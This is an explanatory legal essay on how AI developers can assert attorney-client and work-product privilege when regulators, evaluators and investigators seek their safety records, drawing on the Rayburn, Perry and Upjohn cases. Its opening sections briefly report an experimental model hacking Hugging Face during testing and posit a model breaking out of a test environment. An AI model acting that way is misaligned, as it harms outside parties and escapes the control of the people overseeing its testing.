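# Protecting privileged records when regulators and auditors get access to AI developers' safety materials

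## Privileged records and outside access to AI developers

AI developers keep detailed records of how their models behave, including safety test results, transcripts of what software agents did, and incident reports. Regulators, government evaluators, auditors and investigators increasingly want to read them. Some of these records are privileged, which means the developer can legally withhold them even from outsiders who could otherwise demand them. Privileged and ordinary records are often stored in the same folder, so someone has to read them all to separate them.

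After a safety incident, a government evaluator might ask a developer for all its related records. These could include test logs that record step by step what the model did and engineers' messages from the week of the incident. They could also include a report on the causes, which the company's lawyers commissioned from a security firm because they expected lawsuits, and a memo in which one of those lawyers tells management how far the company may be liable. The evaluator has good reason to want the logs and messages at once, and the company has good reason to keep the memo confidential. The report is a harder case because it probably contains the clearest account of what went wrong, but the lawyers obtained it to prepare for litigation.

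Real requests are about this broad. In August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI about a July incident in which an experimental OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) required OpenAI to produce all documents relating to the intrusion or to the model testing that led to it, and defined "relating to" as relevant in any way. That wording would cover all four documents in the example. The subpoena also required the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing, along with the documents on each complaint. Employees may well have copied a lawyer on some of those complaints, so a single email thread can contain both ordinary and privileged material.

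### Who asks, and how the records leave the company

A regulator enforces a statute and can usually compel a developer to answer. A government evaluator, a public body that tests models, more often works by agreement with the developer. A private auditor works under a contract, sometimes because a law requires the audit. An incident investigator works for a government or independently to reconstruct what went wrong. A prosecutor looks for evidence of a crime.

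A regulator that investigates a company may later sue it. California's attorney general announced an investigative subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and by mid-November had sued the company over the Hugging Face hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). In October, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Such demands help the agency gather evidence ahead of possible litigation, according to Stanciuc (*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*, 2026). A company that gives a regulator its lawyers' memo may therefore be giving it to an opponent in a future lawsuit.

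The means of access matters as much as who is asking. The recipient of a subpoena searches its own files and hands over what the order covers by a set date, and it can first ask a court to narrow or cancel the order. With a search warrant, agents take the records themselves, usually without notice, and any legal challenge comes afterwards. A judge has to approve the warrant beforehand, on a showing of probable cause, which roughly means good grounds to expect evidence of a crime. Many agencies can issue subpoenas on their own authority, and the Congressional Research Service report *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations* lists the lack of judicial approval and of a probable cause requirement among the objections to using them in criminal cases. A warrant is therefore harder for the government to get, but it removes the company's chance to review the records before the government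 does.

A subpoena is one kind of document request. In any document request, the developer collects, reviews and hands over the records, whether under an order, a statute or an agreement. Evaluators and auditors may instead have direct access, meaning they search or work in the developer's own systems or on its premises. They may then open records that nobody has reviewed first. An evaluator could find the liability memo by searching for the name of the incident, even if neither side intended it.

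### What privilege protects and who holds it

PLI's *Attorney-Client Privilege Answer Book 2017* defines attorney-client privilege as covering a confidential communication between attorney and client "made for the purpose of seeking or obtaining legal advice." The client is the privilege holder, the person or body entitled to claim the privilege or give it up. The Massachusetts *Guide to Evidence Section 502. Attorney-client privilege* (2026) specifies that a client can be a corporation, so the privilege in the liability memo belongs to the company, not to the lawyer who wrote it or the executive who read it. American courts accept that advice from in-house lawyers may be privileged, but many other countries treat it differently, according to Baker McKenzie's *Scope of privilege*. A developer with offices in two countries may therefore be able to withhold an in-house lawyer's memo in one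 but not the other.

The usual reason for attorney-client privilege is that clients will tell their lawyers the truth only if they trust that it will not be used against them later. In most US jurisdictions the privilege is absolute, meaning that an opponent cannot overcome it by showing a great need for the document. Courts construe it narrowly in return, and the party claiming it must prove that it applies, as *Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product-Immunity* explains. A party that claims it carelessly risks waiver, the loss of the privilege. Holders most often waive it by showing the record to an outsider, and a federal agency can count as one.

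Work-product protection covers more material than attorney-client privilege but is easier to overcome. The Federal Rules of Evidence, which Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Article V. Privileges (Rules 501-502)*, define it as the protection for material "prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial." The material need not be a communication with a lawyer, so the security firm's report may qualify even though engineers wrote every page. But an opponent with a substantial need for the material can sometimes get it. The company holds this protection, and in US practice its lawyers can usually assert it too. Whether the report would qualify depends on why the company wanted it, which is a difficult question for safety records generally.

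Neither protection has a single source. Federal courts develop privilege law case by case, but they apply a state's privilege law in civil suits that rest on that state's law. A developer that responds to inquiries from Alabama, California and the FTC about one incident may have to defend the same memo under several bodies of law, though the definitions do not differ radically from state to state.

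Legislative privilege comes from the US Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which provides that members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other place" for what they say in either House. *The Speech or Debate Clause*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes how courts have applied the Clause to other legislative acts, such as preparing committee reports, and to demands for documents about them. The protection is absolute where the Clause applies, but it does not cover press releases, newsletters or bribes. Members hold the privilege, their aides share in it, and it also protects Congress as an institution, but AI developers have no equivalent privilege.

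Companies also keep records secret for reasons that are easy to confuse with privilege. The test logs may reveal how the developer trains its models, which is a trade secret, and a contract with a customer may oblige the company to keep parts of the engineers' messages confidential. Trade secrecy and confidentiality mostly limit who else may see a record after the company hands it over. The company can ask a regulator to keep the logs away from competitors and out of public files, but it usually cannot refuse to let the regulator read them. Privilege, by contrast, is a ground for withholding the record from the regulator. The Alabama subpoena's production instructions, for example, bar OpenAI from masking any part of a document except to redact attorney-client and work-product material. Marking a test log "confidential" does not make it privileged, and a developer that withholds the log on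 that ground has probably misunderstood its legal position.

### Two orders of review

Suppose the company makes a pre-disclosure claim, asserting privilege before anyone outside sees the folder. Its lawyers review the folder and release the test logs and the engineers' messages, perhaps with a few lines blacked out where an engineer asked the legal department a question. They withhold the liability memo under attorney-client privilege and the commissioned report under work-product protection. They then list both on a privilege log, with enough detail about each record for someone to test the claim without seeing the contents. The Alabama Attorney General's Office prescribed what such a log must contain: an identifying number, the type and date of the document, a brief description of its subject, the names and titles of its authors and recipients, and the privilege claimed with the basis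 for it. OpenAI must also preserve whatever it withholds, unaltered. If the investigator doubts the claim over the report, a neutral reviewer (a judge, a court-appointed special master, or an independent lawyer) can decide it before anyone on the government's side reads the report.

Now suppose the government obtains the whole folder and first gives it to a filter team, made up of staff who have no part in the investigation. The team reads all four documents, passes on the logs and the messages, withholds the memo, and decides whether to pass on the report. The US Justice Department uses such teams to keep prosecutors away from privileged documents, as Steinberg and Veile (2022) describe in *As White Collar Action Ramps up in 2022*. In the simplest version, the team sends whatever it considers unprivileged straight to the investigators, and the company learns of a mistake afterwards, if at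 all.

One intermediate arrangement lets the privilege holder challenge the filter team's sorting before the investigators receive anything, and Steinberg and Veile found some consensus emerging in favor of it. This helps the company considerably, because an error about the report can be corrected before the investigators see it. But it is not a pre-disclosure claim, because government employees have already read the memo by the time the company objects. How much that matters depends on how well the filter team is kept separate from the investigators, and on whether the harm comes from the investigators using the memo or from anyone in government reading it.

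### Why the order matters

A clawback rule requires that a privileged record disclosed by mistake be returned and not used, but the reader may still remember what it said. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested how much such knowledge affects sitting judges' decisions. The judges had to decide a contract dispute in which a freelance consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit. Some of them first had to rule on whether a taped conversation between the consultant and his lawyer was privileged, and so learned that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit.

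Of the 45 judges who never learned of the tape, 25 (56 percent) found for the consultant. Of the 24 who learned of it and ruled it privileged, only 7 (29 percent) did. The 12 judges who ruled that the studio could have the tape reached similar verdicts, with 3 (25 percent) finding for the consultant. Because the 24 were grouped by their own ruling, they may not be quite comparable with the 45 who never learned of the tape. But the gap remains when everyone who learned what was on the tape is counted, since only 10 of those 36 (28 percent) found for the consultant.

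The groups were small, the case was hypothetical, and the tape was unusually damaging evidence. In another scenario, the judges did manage to ignore a confession that the police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. Wistrich and colleagues concluded from earlier research, mostly on mock jurors, that people are better at disregarding information when it is not vivid, when they do not need it for a sound decision, and above all when something has cast doubt on its credibility. A lawyer's candid memo on liability meets none of these conditions, so it would be hard to disregard.

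The experiment concerns judges and does not measure what investigators do with privileged material, but the problem seems likely to be worse for investigators in one respect. A judge produces a verdict that someone can review, whereas an investigator who has read the memo may know which engineer to interview first and which week of logs to request, and will perhaps not remember where the idea came from.

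All this favours letting the company review the records first, but the investigator also has a case, based on speed and completeness. If a model has broken out of a test environment, the investigator wants to know whether it could do so again next week, and privilege review can delay the answer by weeks. In that time, logs get overwritten and people forget details. The company also makes the first decision about what to withhold, and it has an interest in claiming privilege too broadly. A privilege log makes it possible to challenge a wrongful claim, but only if the entry is detailed enough to raise suspicion and someone has time to pursue it. Steinberg and Veile, who write for the companies' side, advise privilege holders to offer the court fixed timelines for review, logs and disputes, which suggests that judges take complaints about delay seriously.

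Wrongly withholding a report is also easier to correct than wrongly disclosing a privileged memo. A neutral reviewer can order the company to release the full report later, but an investigator who has read the memo cannot be made to forget it. This would be reason enough to err toward withholding if delay were harmless, but after a safety incident, delay may do considerable harm.

According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court held in the 2007 Rayburn ruling that the FBI's search of a congressman's office had violated the Speech or Debate Clause, and ordered that he have the chance to claim legislative privilege before the Justice Department reviewed the seized material. Outside access to AI developers might follow the same order, with the company claiming privilege before disclosure. Whether that would work depends on which parts of the ruling can apply to a company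 rather than a member of Congress, and on how much delay, error and lost evidence the procedure would cause.

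## What the Rayburn ruling decided

The Rayburn case grew out of a Justice Department investigation, begun in spring 2005, into whether Representative William Jefferson of Louisiana had taken bribes to promote business ventures in West Africa. Jefferson and his chief of staff received subpoenas that summer, but months of effort produced no records, according to the department's later request for Supreme Court review, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Garre, Fisher and colleagues). In May 2006 the department asked for a warrant to search Jefferson's office, Room 2113 of the Rayburn House Office Building. The executive branch had never before searched the office of a sitting member of Congress.

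### The search of Room 2113

A federal district judge found probable cause and signed the warrant, which covered only non-legislative records, on May 18, 2006. Judge Rogers (2007) described the search in *United States v. Rayburn House Office Building, Room 2113*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. More than a dozen FBI agents entered the office on the night of Saturday, May 20, and spent about 18 hours there. They read every paper record in the office and copied all the hard drives without opening the files. They left with the copies and two boxes of paper. After the agents arrived, Jefferson, his lawyer and the House's lawyers could not enter the room.

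The department had planned how to handle privileged papers. The agents who searched the office had no substantive role in the investigation and were not allowed to reveal politically sensitive or irrelevant material they happened to see. They were to give the seized records to a filter team of two Justice Department lawyers and an FBI agent. The team would return anything irrelevant or clearly privileged. It would send unprivileged records to the prosecutors, with copies to Jefferson's lawyer within 10 business days of the search. Potentially privileged records would go to the district court unless Jefferson agreed to their use, and his lawyer would get a log and copies within 20 business days.

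The weak point was the handling of records that the team considered unprivileged. Those records would go straight to the prosecutors without further review, as Jefferson's lawyers told the Supreme Court in *Brief in Opposition* (Trout, Jackson and Solomon, 2008).

The filter team never started work. The department froze its own review, Jefferson went to court on May 24, and the next day the President ordered the Attorney General to seal the material. The department then offered to give Jefferson copies of everything and let him object before the prosecutors received anything, but only after the filter team had read the material. In July the district judge upheld the search, reasoning that agents could incidentally see some privileged papers so long as the warrant sought only unprivileged ones. Jefferson appealed, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on August 3, 2007.

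### Why the filter team was not enough

The court's argument runs as follows:

1. Legislative privilege protects a member's legislative records from disclosure to the executive branch, and not only from use as evidence.
2. Where the privilege applies it is absolute, so a court does not weigh it against the needs of an investigation.
3. Agents who read the office's papers under a warrant compelled the disclosure of legislative records.
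4. A search procedure that gives the member no chance to claim privilege before agents read the records therefore violates the Speech or Debate Clause.

Most of the later disagreement is about whether the privilege covers disclosure at all. The Supreme Court had never said that it does, but the D.C. Circuit had, in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Williams* (1995), when private litigants subpoenaed two members of a House subcommittee for documents. It held that documents can reveal as much as testimony, because what Congress is looking at gives clues to what it may do next. Judge Rogers took from that case the principle that disclosure disrupts legislative work regardless of what the reader later does with the papers. Members and their staff write frank and sometimes embarrassing things to one another, and they will probably write less freely if they expect FBI agents to read them.

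The privilege rules out a filter team because it is absolute. In *Weatherford v. Bursey* (1977), a right-to-counsel case, the Supreme Court had distinguished between a government agent learning privileged information and the prosecution team learning it. The case for filter teams rests on much the same distinction. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that the Speech or Debate Clause raises different considerations and that an absolute privilege cannot be balanced against other interests. The searching agents and filter lawyers belonged to the executive branch, like the prosecutors, so keeping them apart from the prosecutors did not cure the violation.

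The department also argued that any exposure had been incidental. The court disagreed, because the agents had to read all the papers in the office to find those that matched the warrant, and some were bound to be legislative. They read the privileged records deliberately, to find the others.

The department's best precedent was *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), in which the Supreme Court declined to require that the press get a chance to argue in court before officers search its premises with a warrant. The department reasoned that a congressman likewise has no right to be heard first. Rogers replied that the Court had not considered in *Zurcher* whether the design of a particular search made it unlawful, and that the newspaper had no privilege that absolutely shielded its records. Jefferson also wanted only a chance to claim privilege after the agents arrived and before they read his records,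 not a hearing before the search. This answer is convincing for a member of Congress, but it leaves *Zurcher* in force for anyone without an absolute privilege, which matters for whether the reasoning applies to a company.

### What the court still allowed

The holding is narrower than its reputation suggests. The agents violated the Clause when they read the paper files but not when they copied the drives, because no one in the executive branch had yet looked at a potentially privileged electronic document. The government could therefore seize everything before Jefferson claimed privilege, as long as it did not read what it took. This is probably the most useful part of the ruling for an investigator who fears that evidence will disappear, because an unread copy preserves the records while the privilege holder reviews them.

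The remedy was also limited. Jefferson wanted every seized document back, privileged or not, partly to deter similar searches. The court held that he was entitled only to the privileged records, which the department said it had never wanted, and all copies of them. It saw little need for deterrence because the department had followed judge-approved procedures in good faith. It also noted that Jefferson had copies of the seized documents and did not claim that losing the originals had disrupted his office. The agents who had searched the office could not disclose any privileged contents, and they had to stay out of the prosecution except on questions of whether a record matched the warrant. The judges were not deciding whether the Fourth Amendment, which governs searches, required a court to exclude any evidence.

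The court also did not require advance notice. A lawyer for the House had suggested that the Capitol Police seal the office so that nothing could leave it, and that the search then go ahead with the member present. The court mentioned sealing as one possible method but left the design to Congress and the executive branch. In *Members Only*, a law review note on the case, Friel (2008) credited the court with applying its precedents skillfully but faulted it for giving no clear method for balancing the two branches' interests. That is a fair criticism of the opinion, but the court had written a procedure a year earlier, while the appeal was pending, and cited it as an example of how to limit the burden on judges.

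### The remand order as a working model

The procedure was in an order of July 28, 2006, which sent the seized records back to the district court for a privilege review. It worked like this:

1. The executive branch stops all review of the seized material.
2. The district court gives the congressman copies of everything seized on paper.
3. The court searches the copied drives for the terms listed in the warrant and gives him a list of the records that match.
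4. He reviews the records and has two days to submit his claims, document by document, to the judge alone.
5. The judge privately reads only the records he has claimed and decides whether each is legislative.

On November 14, 2006, at the department's request, the appeals court allowed the government to read whatever Jefferson conceded was not privileged. The court should have allowed this from the start, because investigators had waited three and a half months for papers that nobody was disputing.

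Jefferson received about 47,000 pages and claimed privilege over roughly half of the paper records and 41 percent of the electronic ones, according to Trout and colleagues. Garre and colleagues put the total claimed at more than 18,000 pages. Many of these pages were collected because of the warrant's search terms, about 100 in all, which included common surnames such as Jackson and Simmons. The court had to narrow the search when the results became unmanageable. Even then, it produced over 45,000 pages, most of them unrelated to the investigation, according to the defense.

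By December 2007, almost 17 months after the order, the district court had still made no findings on the disputed records. The department decided not to delay Jefferson's trial for them, although it said that the seized evidence remained relevant to its investigation of other people. A jury in Virginia later convicted him of bribery and other crimes (Appellate Daily, 2011). Investigators had evidence besides the office files, including $90,000 in his freezer and guilty pleas from two people who admitted bribing him or conspiring to do so. A prosecution that depended on the office files might have been delayed or failed.

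The department also complained that, because Jefferson submitted his claims to the judge alone, the government could not concede the good ones or contest the bad ones, and the judge had thousands of pages with only one party's account of each. Jefferson's lawyers answered that an absolute privilege required this, and that the department had already sent the judge a long memorandum on how far the privilege reached. The complaint still deserves some weight. A memorandum on the law helps, but the government cannot argue about a particular letter it knows nothing about. A privilege log would have helped, and the judge in a later case required one.

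### Judge Henderson's objections

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson agreed that Jefferson should not get all his papers back, but she disagreed with Rogers that the search had violated the Clause. Her main argument starts from the word "questioned" in the Clause. A subpoena makes its recipient act but a search warrant does not, so in her view agents who carry boxes out of an office have not questioned anyone. *Brown & Williamson* concerned a civil subpoena, and what the court said there about criminal cases was not part of its decision.

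She also disputed what the privilege is for. Its core is speech in the chamber, which is public. The Clause came out of a long struggle in which English monarchs used the courts to punish members of Parliament for what they said, and it protects a legislator's freedom to speak openly and does not give him a right to secrecy. In the Supreme Court's criminal cases, she argued, the violation lay in using legislative acts as evidence against a member, not in the government's having seen them. If use is the harm, the filter team was an adequate safeguard, since no arguably privileged document could have reached the prosecutors without a judge's approval. (Trout and colleagues disputed that last point, because under the original plan the team alone decided which documents were arguable.)

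Henderson's practical objection is harder to answer. The government had tried subpoenas for months and failed, partly because Jefferson invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. Warrants are meant for that situation. If agents must seal the office and let the target sort his own papers before they look, she wrote, the difference between a warrant and a subpoena effectively disappears. He could invoke the Fifth Amendment again, and the investigation would be no further along. She added that the sorting would take up far more of a congressman's time than the search had.

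The strength of Henderson's objection depends on who holds the records during the sorting. The objection is strong if the target goes through the originals in a sealed room, because investigators have to trust him to show them everything. It is much weaker if the government has already copied the files, as it had with Jefferson's drives. The target then cannot conceal or destroy anything, and he does not have to produce anything. He can only name the documents he wants a judge to examine, and if he names none, the government gets them all. The only part of the objection that remains is the delay, which copying does not prevent.

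She also warned that the rule would affect other investigative techniques. If mere exposure to legislative material is a violation, she reasoned, agents might be unable to search a member's home or car, or to interview an aide who mentions a bill while volunteering information about a crime. Jefferson's lawyers called these fears exaggerated and noted that the case involved none of those techniques. Fifteen years later, the government had to apply the rule to a congressman's personal phone.

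The full D.C. Circuit voted 5 to 4 not to rehear the case, with one judge recused, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in March 2008. Such a refusal does not endorse the ruling. Jefferson's lawyers had also given the justices a non-constitutional reason to refuse, arguing that the department was already entitled to every unprivileged record and would gain no more evidence from a reversal.

### Appeals courts that rejected the disclosure rule

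The rule binds federal courts only in the D.C. Circuit. The appeals court for the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, had held in 1978 that legislative privilege bars the use of records as evidence but not their disclosure. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, considered the Rayburn ruling and refused to follow it.

In *United States v. Renzi* (2011), prosecutors had charged Representative Richard Renzi of Arizona with extortion and fraud, alleging that he offered to support legislation in exchange for a private land purchase that would benefit one of his creditors. The Ninth Circuit held that such negotiations are not legislative acts. It also declined to recognize what it called a "grandiose, yet apparently shy, privilege of non-disclosure," as quoted by Appellate Daily. According to City Ethics' *A Ninth Circuit Decision on Legislative Immunity and Legislative Acts*,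 the judges did not think that distracting legislators from their work was the main harm the Clause addresses, and they gave weight to the executive's ability to investigate corrupt members.

Even under a rule that bars only use, the Ninth Circuit agreed that a court cannot let an indictment stand if it depends on privileged material, and that judges may look behind the indictment to see what the grand jury heard. Renzi's indictment survived because it did not depend on such material. The court's position on civil cases is less clear. An earlier Ninth Circuit decision had protected a congressman from civil discovery about his sources, and the *Renzi* judges distinguished it without overruling it. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017) therefore describes both courts as rejecting the disclosure rule "at least in criminal cases."

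The Third Circuit took up the question after the FBI obtained a warrant for the Gmail account of Representative Chaka Fattah of Pennsylvania, who used it for both personal and congressional business. Google told Fattah about the warrant and held back the emails for seven days so that he could object, a chance Jefferson never had. Writing for the court in *In Re Search of Electronic Communications*, Fuentes (2015) dismissed Fattah's Speech or Debate claims for lack of jurisdiction, reasoning that the Clause lets investigators read legislative records and forbids only their use as evidence. Ambro, in the same case, would have accepted jurisdiction but agreed that the Clause creates no privilege of confidentiality.

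Judge Fuentes wrote that disclosing attorney-client communications does damage that no later remedy can repair, whereas Fattah had "no bell to unring." So the court that most firmly rejected a non-disclosure rule for legislators assumed that attorney-client privilege partly restricts who may read a document.

The two sides disagree about what legislative privilege has to prevent. If the danger is that a hostile government will prosecute legislators for their speeches and votes, keeping legislative acts out of evidence is enough. But an administration could also search a critic's office for political reasons and never bring charges. As Trout and colleagues argued, a rule about evidence would give no protection then, because there would be no trial at which to exclude anything. This seems to be the best argument for the D.C. Circuit's position. Under the Rayburn ruling, asserting the privilege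 gets a member only a judge's review, so Fuentes's fear that members could escape investigation simply by asserting it is overstated. The delay caused by that review is a separate problem, best documented in the case of Representative Scott Perry's phone.

### The procedure on Representative Perry's phone

On August 9, 2022, FBI agents investigating efforts to overturn the 2020 presidential election took Pennsylvania congressman Scott Perry's phone, copied its contents and promptly returned it. A judge in Pennsylvania had authorized them to copy the data but not to read it. To read the data, the government got a second warrant on August 18 from the district court in Washington, with a review protocol based on the Rayburn ruling. The protocol gave Perry 30 days to claim privilege, and the government could then ask a judge to decide the claims. Perry received his own copy of the data on August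 23.

The choice of court may have mattered a good deal. Pennsylvania is in the Third Circuit, where legislative privilege does not prevent investigators from reading privileged records. If the government had also asked a court there for permission to read the phone's contents, Perry might have had no right to assert the privilege before investigators read them.

Review under the protocol soon fell behind schedule. The government gave Perry 14 extra days, and in October he asked for more. At a hearing on October 18, his lawyer agreed to review the remaining 9,660 records at 800 per business day. *In the Matter of the Search of the Forensic Copy* (Howell, 2022) records that nine business days later the actual rate was about 265 per day. At that rate, reviewing the 9,660 records would take about 36 working days instead of about 12. Judge Howell warned Perry that he could forfeit the privilege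 if he continued at that pace.

Howell also settled two questions that the Rayburn opinion had left open. The government argued that a phone differs from a congressional office, because an office is certain to contain legislative papers and searching it disrupts legislative work. Howell agreed that these distinctions were valid but considered the Rayburn ruling broad enough to cover texts to staff about a coming vote. She placed the burden of proof on Perry, who had to show for each record that the privilege probably applied. The government could hardly have met that burden, since it had not seen the records.

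Howell's procedure improved on the 2006 remand order. Perry had to give the government weekly privilege logs listing the date, sender, recipients and subject of each record, and hand over any records he did not claim were privileged. The government then had to say which claims it disputed, so that the judge could review only those. Perry had to number each disputed record, sort it into a category and explain his claim. Howell nevertheless remarked in a footnote that members' power to delay investigations was a troubling result of the Rayburn decision, which bound her.

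Perry claimed privilege over 2,219 records. After reading them privately, Howell ordered him on December 28, 2022, to disclose all but 164. She reasoned that a member's informal fact-finding without House authorization is never a legislative act. On appeal, Perry argued that it always is. The D.C. Circuit rejected both positions in *In re Sealed Case* (Rao, 2023) and told the district court to judge each communication on its own facts. It held that messages between members about how to vote on certifying the election were plainly privileged, whatever their political content. It also confirmed that the Rayburn rule covers phones. Finally, it held that the executive branch violates the Clause whenever it views a privileged record, rejecting the government's argument that the rule guarantees only one round of review by a district judge, even if the judge errs.

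The case then went to Chief Judge James Boasberg, who reviewed the 2,055 records still in dispute and sorted them into 31 groups. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *In the Matter of the Search of the Forensic Copy* (2023), he ordered Perry to disclose 1,659 of the records and let him withhold the other 396. Perry had until December 27, 2023, to comply, according to Roll Call's *Federal judge orders Rep. Scott Perry to turn over more than 1,600* (2023).

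| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, Perry's review, Howell's ruling | Aug 9 to Dec 28, 2022 | 141 |
| Appeal | Dec 28, 2022 to Sep 5, 2023 | 251 |
| Boasberg's review and ruling | Sep 5 to Dec 19, 2023 | 105 |
| Total | | 497 |

These figures partly support both sides of the argument about pre-disclosure claims. Three-quarters of Perry's claims ultimately failed, after keeping 1,659 unprivileged records from investigators for more than 16 months, which supports the worry that privilege holders will claim too much. But an experienced judge who read every record herself would have released 396 that turned out to be privileged, because she applied the wrong legal test. A filter team applying the same test would presumably have made the same mistakes, and nobody could have objected beforehand.

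The appeal took half the time. Perry could appeal immediately because legislative privilege concerns the separation of powers, and the D.C. Circuit allows immediate appeals of rulings on such claims. As Rao noted, the Supreme Court refused to allow such appeals for attorney-client privilege in *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* (2009). An ordinary litigant who loses a privilege ruling must usually disclose the document or risk contempt of court. A dispute over a lawyer's memo would therefore probably end sooner than Perry's did, with less chance to correct a judge's mistake before the government reads the memo.

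## Whether the ruling's reasoning applies to a company

The Rayburn ruling interprets the Speech or Debate Clause, which gives companies no privilege, so it does not control access to a company's records. A court, a legislature or an agency could still find the reasoning persuasive and let AI developers claim privilege before anyone in government reads their records. The case for doing so depends on how many of the court's premises remain true when the privilege holder is a company and the disputed record is a lawyer's memo.

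| Premise in the Rayburn ruling | For an AI developer |
|---|---|
| The privilege protects one branch of government from another | Fails |
| The privilege is absolute | Fails, though less clearly for legal advice |
| The privilege covers much of what the holder keeps | Fails |
| Being read is itself the injury | Weakens |
| A government reader cannot unread a record | Holds |

### Source and purpose

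Friel's history of legislative privilege includes the early case of Richard Strode, a member of the House of Commons whom a special miners' court imprisoned in 1512 after he imposed regulation on the tin industry. *Legal and Constitutional Issues Raised by Executive Branch Searches of Legislative Offices* (Rosenberg, Maskell and Tatelman, 2006), a memorandum written for Congress weeks after the search, cites the Supreme Court's view that the Clause exists to protect the legislative process, not for members' "personal or private benefit." The filter lawyers in Jefferson's case were the wrong readers, however discreet, because they worked for the executive branch.

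Nothing comparable separates an AI developer from the government. A company's privilege comes from common law and statute, and it exists to encourage candid legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court's leading decision on companies' privilege, Justice Rehnquist wrote that frank talk between lawyers and clients helps people obey the law. That benefits the public too, but it is unrelated to the balance between branches of government. As the law firm McGuireWoods (2012) notes, attorney-client privilege does not rest on constitutional principles. A criminal defendant's right to counsel separately limits how far the government may intrude, but that right will usually not help a developer answering a regulator's request, because the developer is not a criminal defendant.

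Congress cannot narrow the Speech or Debate Clause by statute, but it could narrow a developer's privilege in a law on access to safety records. In *Upjohn*, the Court checked whether Congress had meant to exclude work-product protection from tax summonses and found no sign of it, which assumes that Congress could have done so. *Sports Direct and Privilege*, by the law firm DAC Beachcroft, explains that the UK Parliament can also override privilege under English law if it does so expressly or by necessary implication. An AI access statute should state the order of review expressly, because courts will probably read silence as leaving the privilege intact.

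### Strength

The Rayburn court relied on the Speech or Debate privilege being absolute. Attorney-client privilege is similar in that an investigator's need for a document generally does not defeat it. But it does not cover advice sought to commit a crime or fraud, and a company can lose it through waiver.

Work-product protection is weaker still. Under the federal rule that governs it, an opponent can obtain ordinary work product by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and cannot get its equivalent without undue hardship. If the developer's systems have since overwritten the logs that the security firm examined, the firm's report on the causes of an incident may be the only detailed account of what the model did, and the investigator would have a very strong need for it. Lawyers' own thinking gets more protection. In *Upjohn*, the U.S. Supreme Court required a far stronger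 showing for lawyers' notes of what employees had told them, because such notes reveal what the lawyers considered important. The Court left open whether any showing would be enough. A developer might therefore plausibly argue that a court should never weigh the investigator's needs against the secrecy of its lawyers' notes, but it cannot make that argument about an engineering report.

Rogers made a similar distinction in the Rayburn opinion. She described attorney-client privilege as one of the privileges "not protected in the Constitution," and she contrasted the legislative privilege with *United States v. Nixon* (1974), which concerned the President's claim to confidentiality. In *Nixon*, as Judge Henderson pointed out, the Supreme Court let a judge read presidential records privately because a criminal prosecution needed the evidence. If a judge can read a President's papers, a company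 will find it hard to argue that no outsider may read its disputed records, but it can more easily argue that the outsider should be a judge.

Under *Zurcher*, a newspaper was not entitled to a hearing before a police search. A developer has no constitutional privilege either, so it probably cannot insist on a hearing before agents arrive with a warrant. On Rogers's reading of the case, though, it can still argue that the agents should let it claim privilege before they read what they have seized.

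Unlike Jefferson, a company risks waiving its privilege through disclosure, which gives it an added reason to claim privilege before outsiders read its records. Jefferson kept his privilege after the FBI read his papers, and he could ask for them back. A developer that lets a visiting evaluator open the liability memo under a voluntary agreement may lose the privilege in later lawsuits by customers or shareholders, unless a statute preserves it.

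### Scope

The *Upjohn* case began with something like an incident review. In January 1976, accountants auditing a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, found that the subsidiary had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to managers abroad. He and outside lawyers also interviewed those managers and about 33 other officers and employees. Upjohn then reported certain payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission and sent a copy of the report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which demanded the questionnaires and interview notes.

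The Supreme Court rejected an appeals court's ruling that the privilege covered only people senior enough to direct the company's response to legal advice. The Court observed that junior employees can get a company into serious legal trouble and often know the facts that its lawyers need. On this reasoning, an engineer's answers to her company's lawyers about a failed containment test can be privileged even if she has no say in what the company does next.

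The same decision puts most safety data outside the privilege, which covers what an engineer tells the company's lawyer but not the facts the engineer knows. Quoting an earlier case, the Court said a client "may not refuse to disclose any relevant fact within his knowledge" merely because he also told his lawyer. The IRS had a list of everyone the lawyers had interviewed and had already questioned about 25 of them. The Court accepted that reading the lawyers' notes would have been more convenient for the IRS, but did not think convenience justified access to them. Test results and agent transcripts usually exist whether or not a lawyer sees them, so a regulator can ask for them directly.

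People sometimes read too much into this distinction. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who said her employer had failed to accommodate her hearing disability. She cited the Court's sentence about facts to try to get the notes of the county lawyer who had investigated her claim. An investigator who asks for a developer's interview notes on the same ground would be making the same mistake, because a lawyer's record of a conversation may be protected even though the investigator can ask about the facts discussed in it.

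Legislative privilege is wider than the privilege a company can claim. In *Brown & Williamson*, it covered a House subcommittee's investigative files, even though they did not describe any specific action by Congress, because gathering information is part of a legislator's protected work. A company does not get the same protection just by gathering information or sending it to a lawyer.

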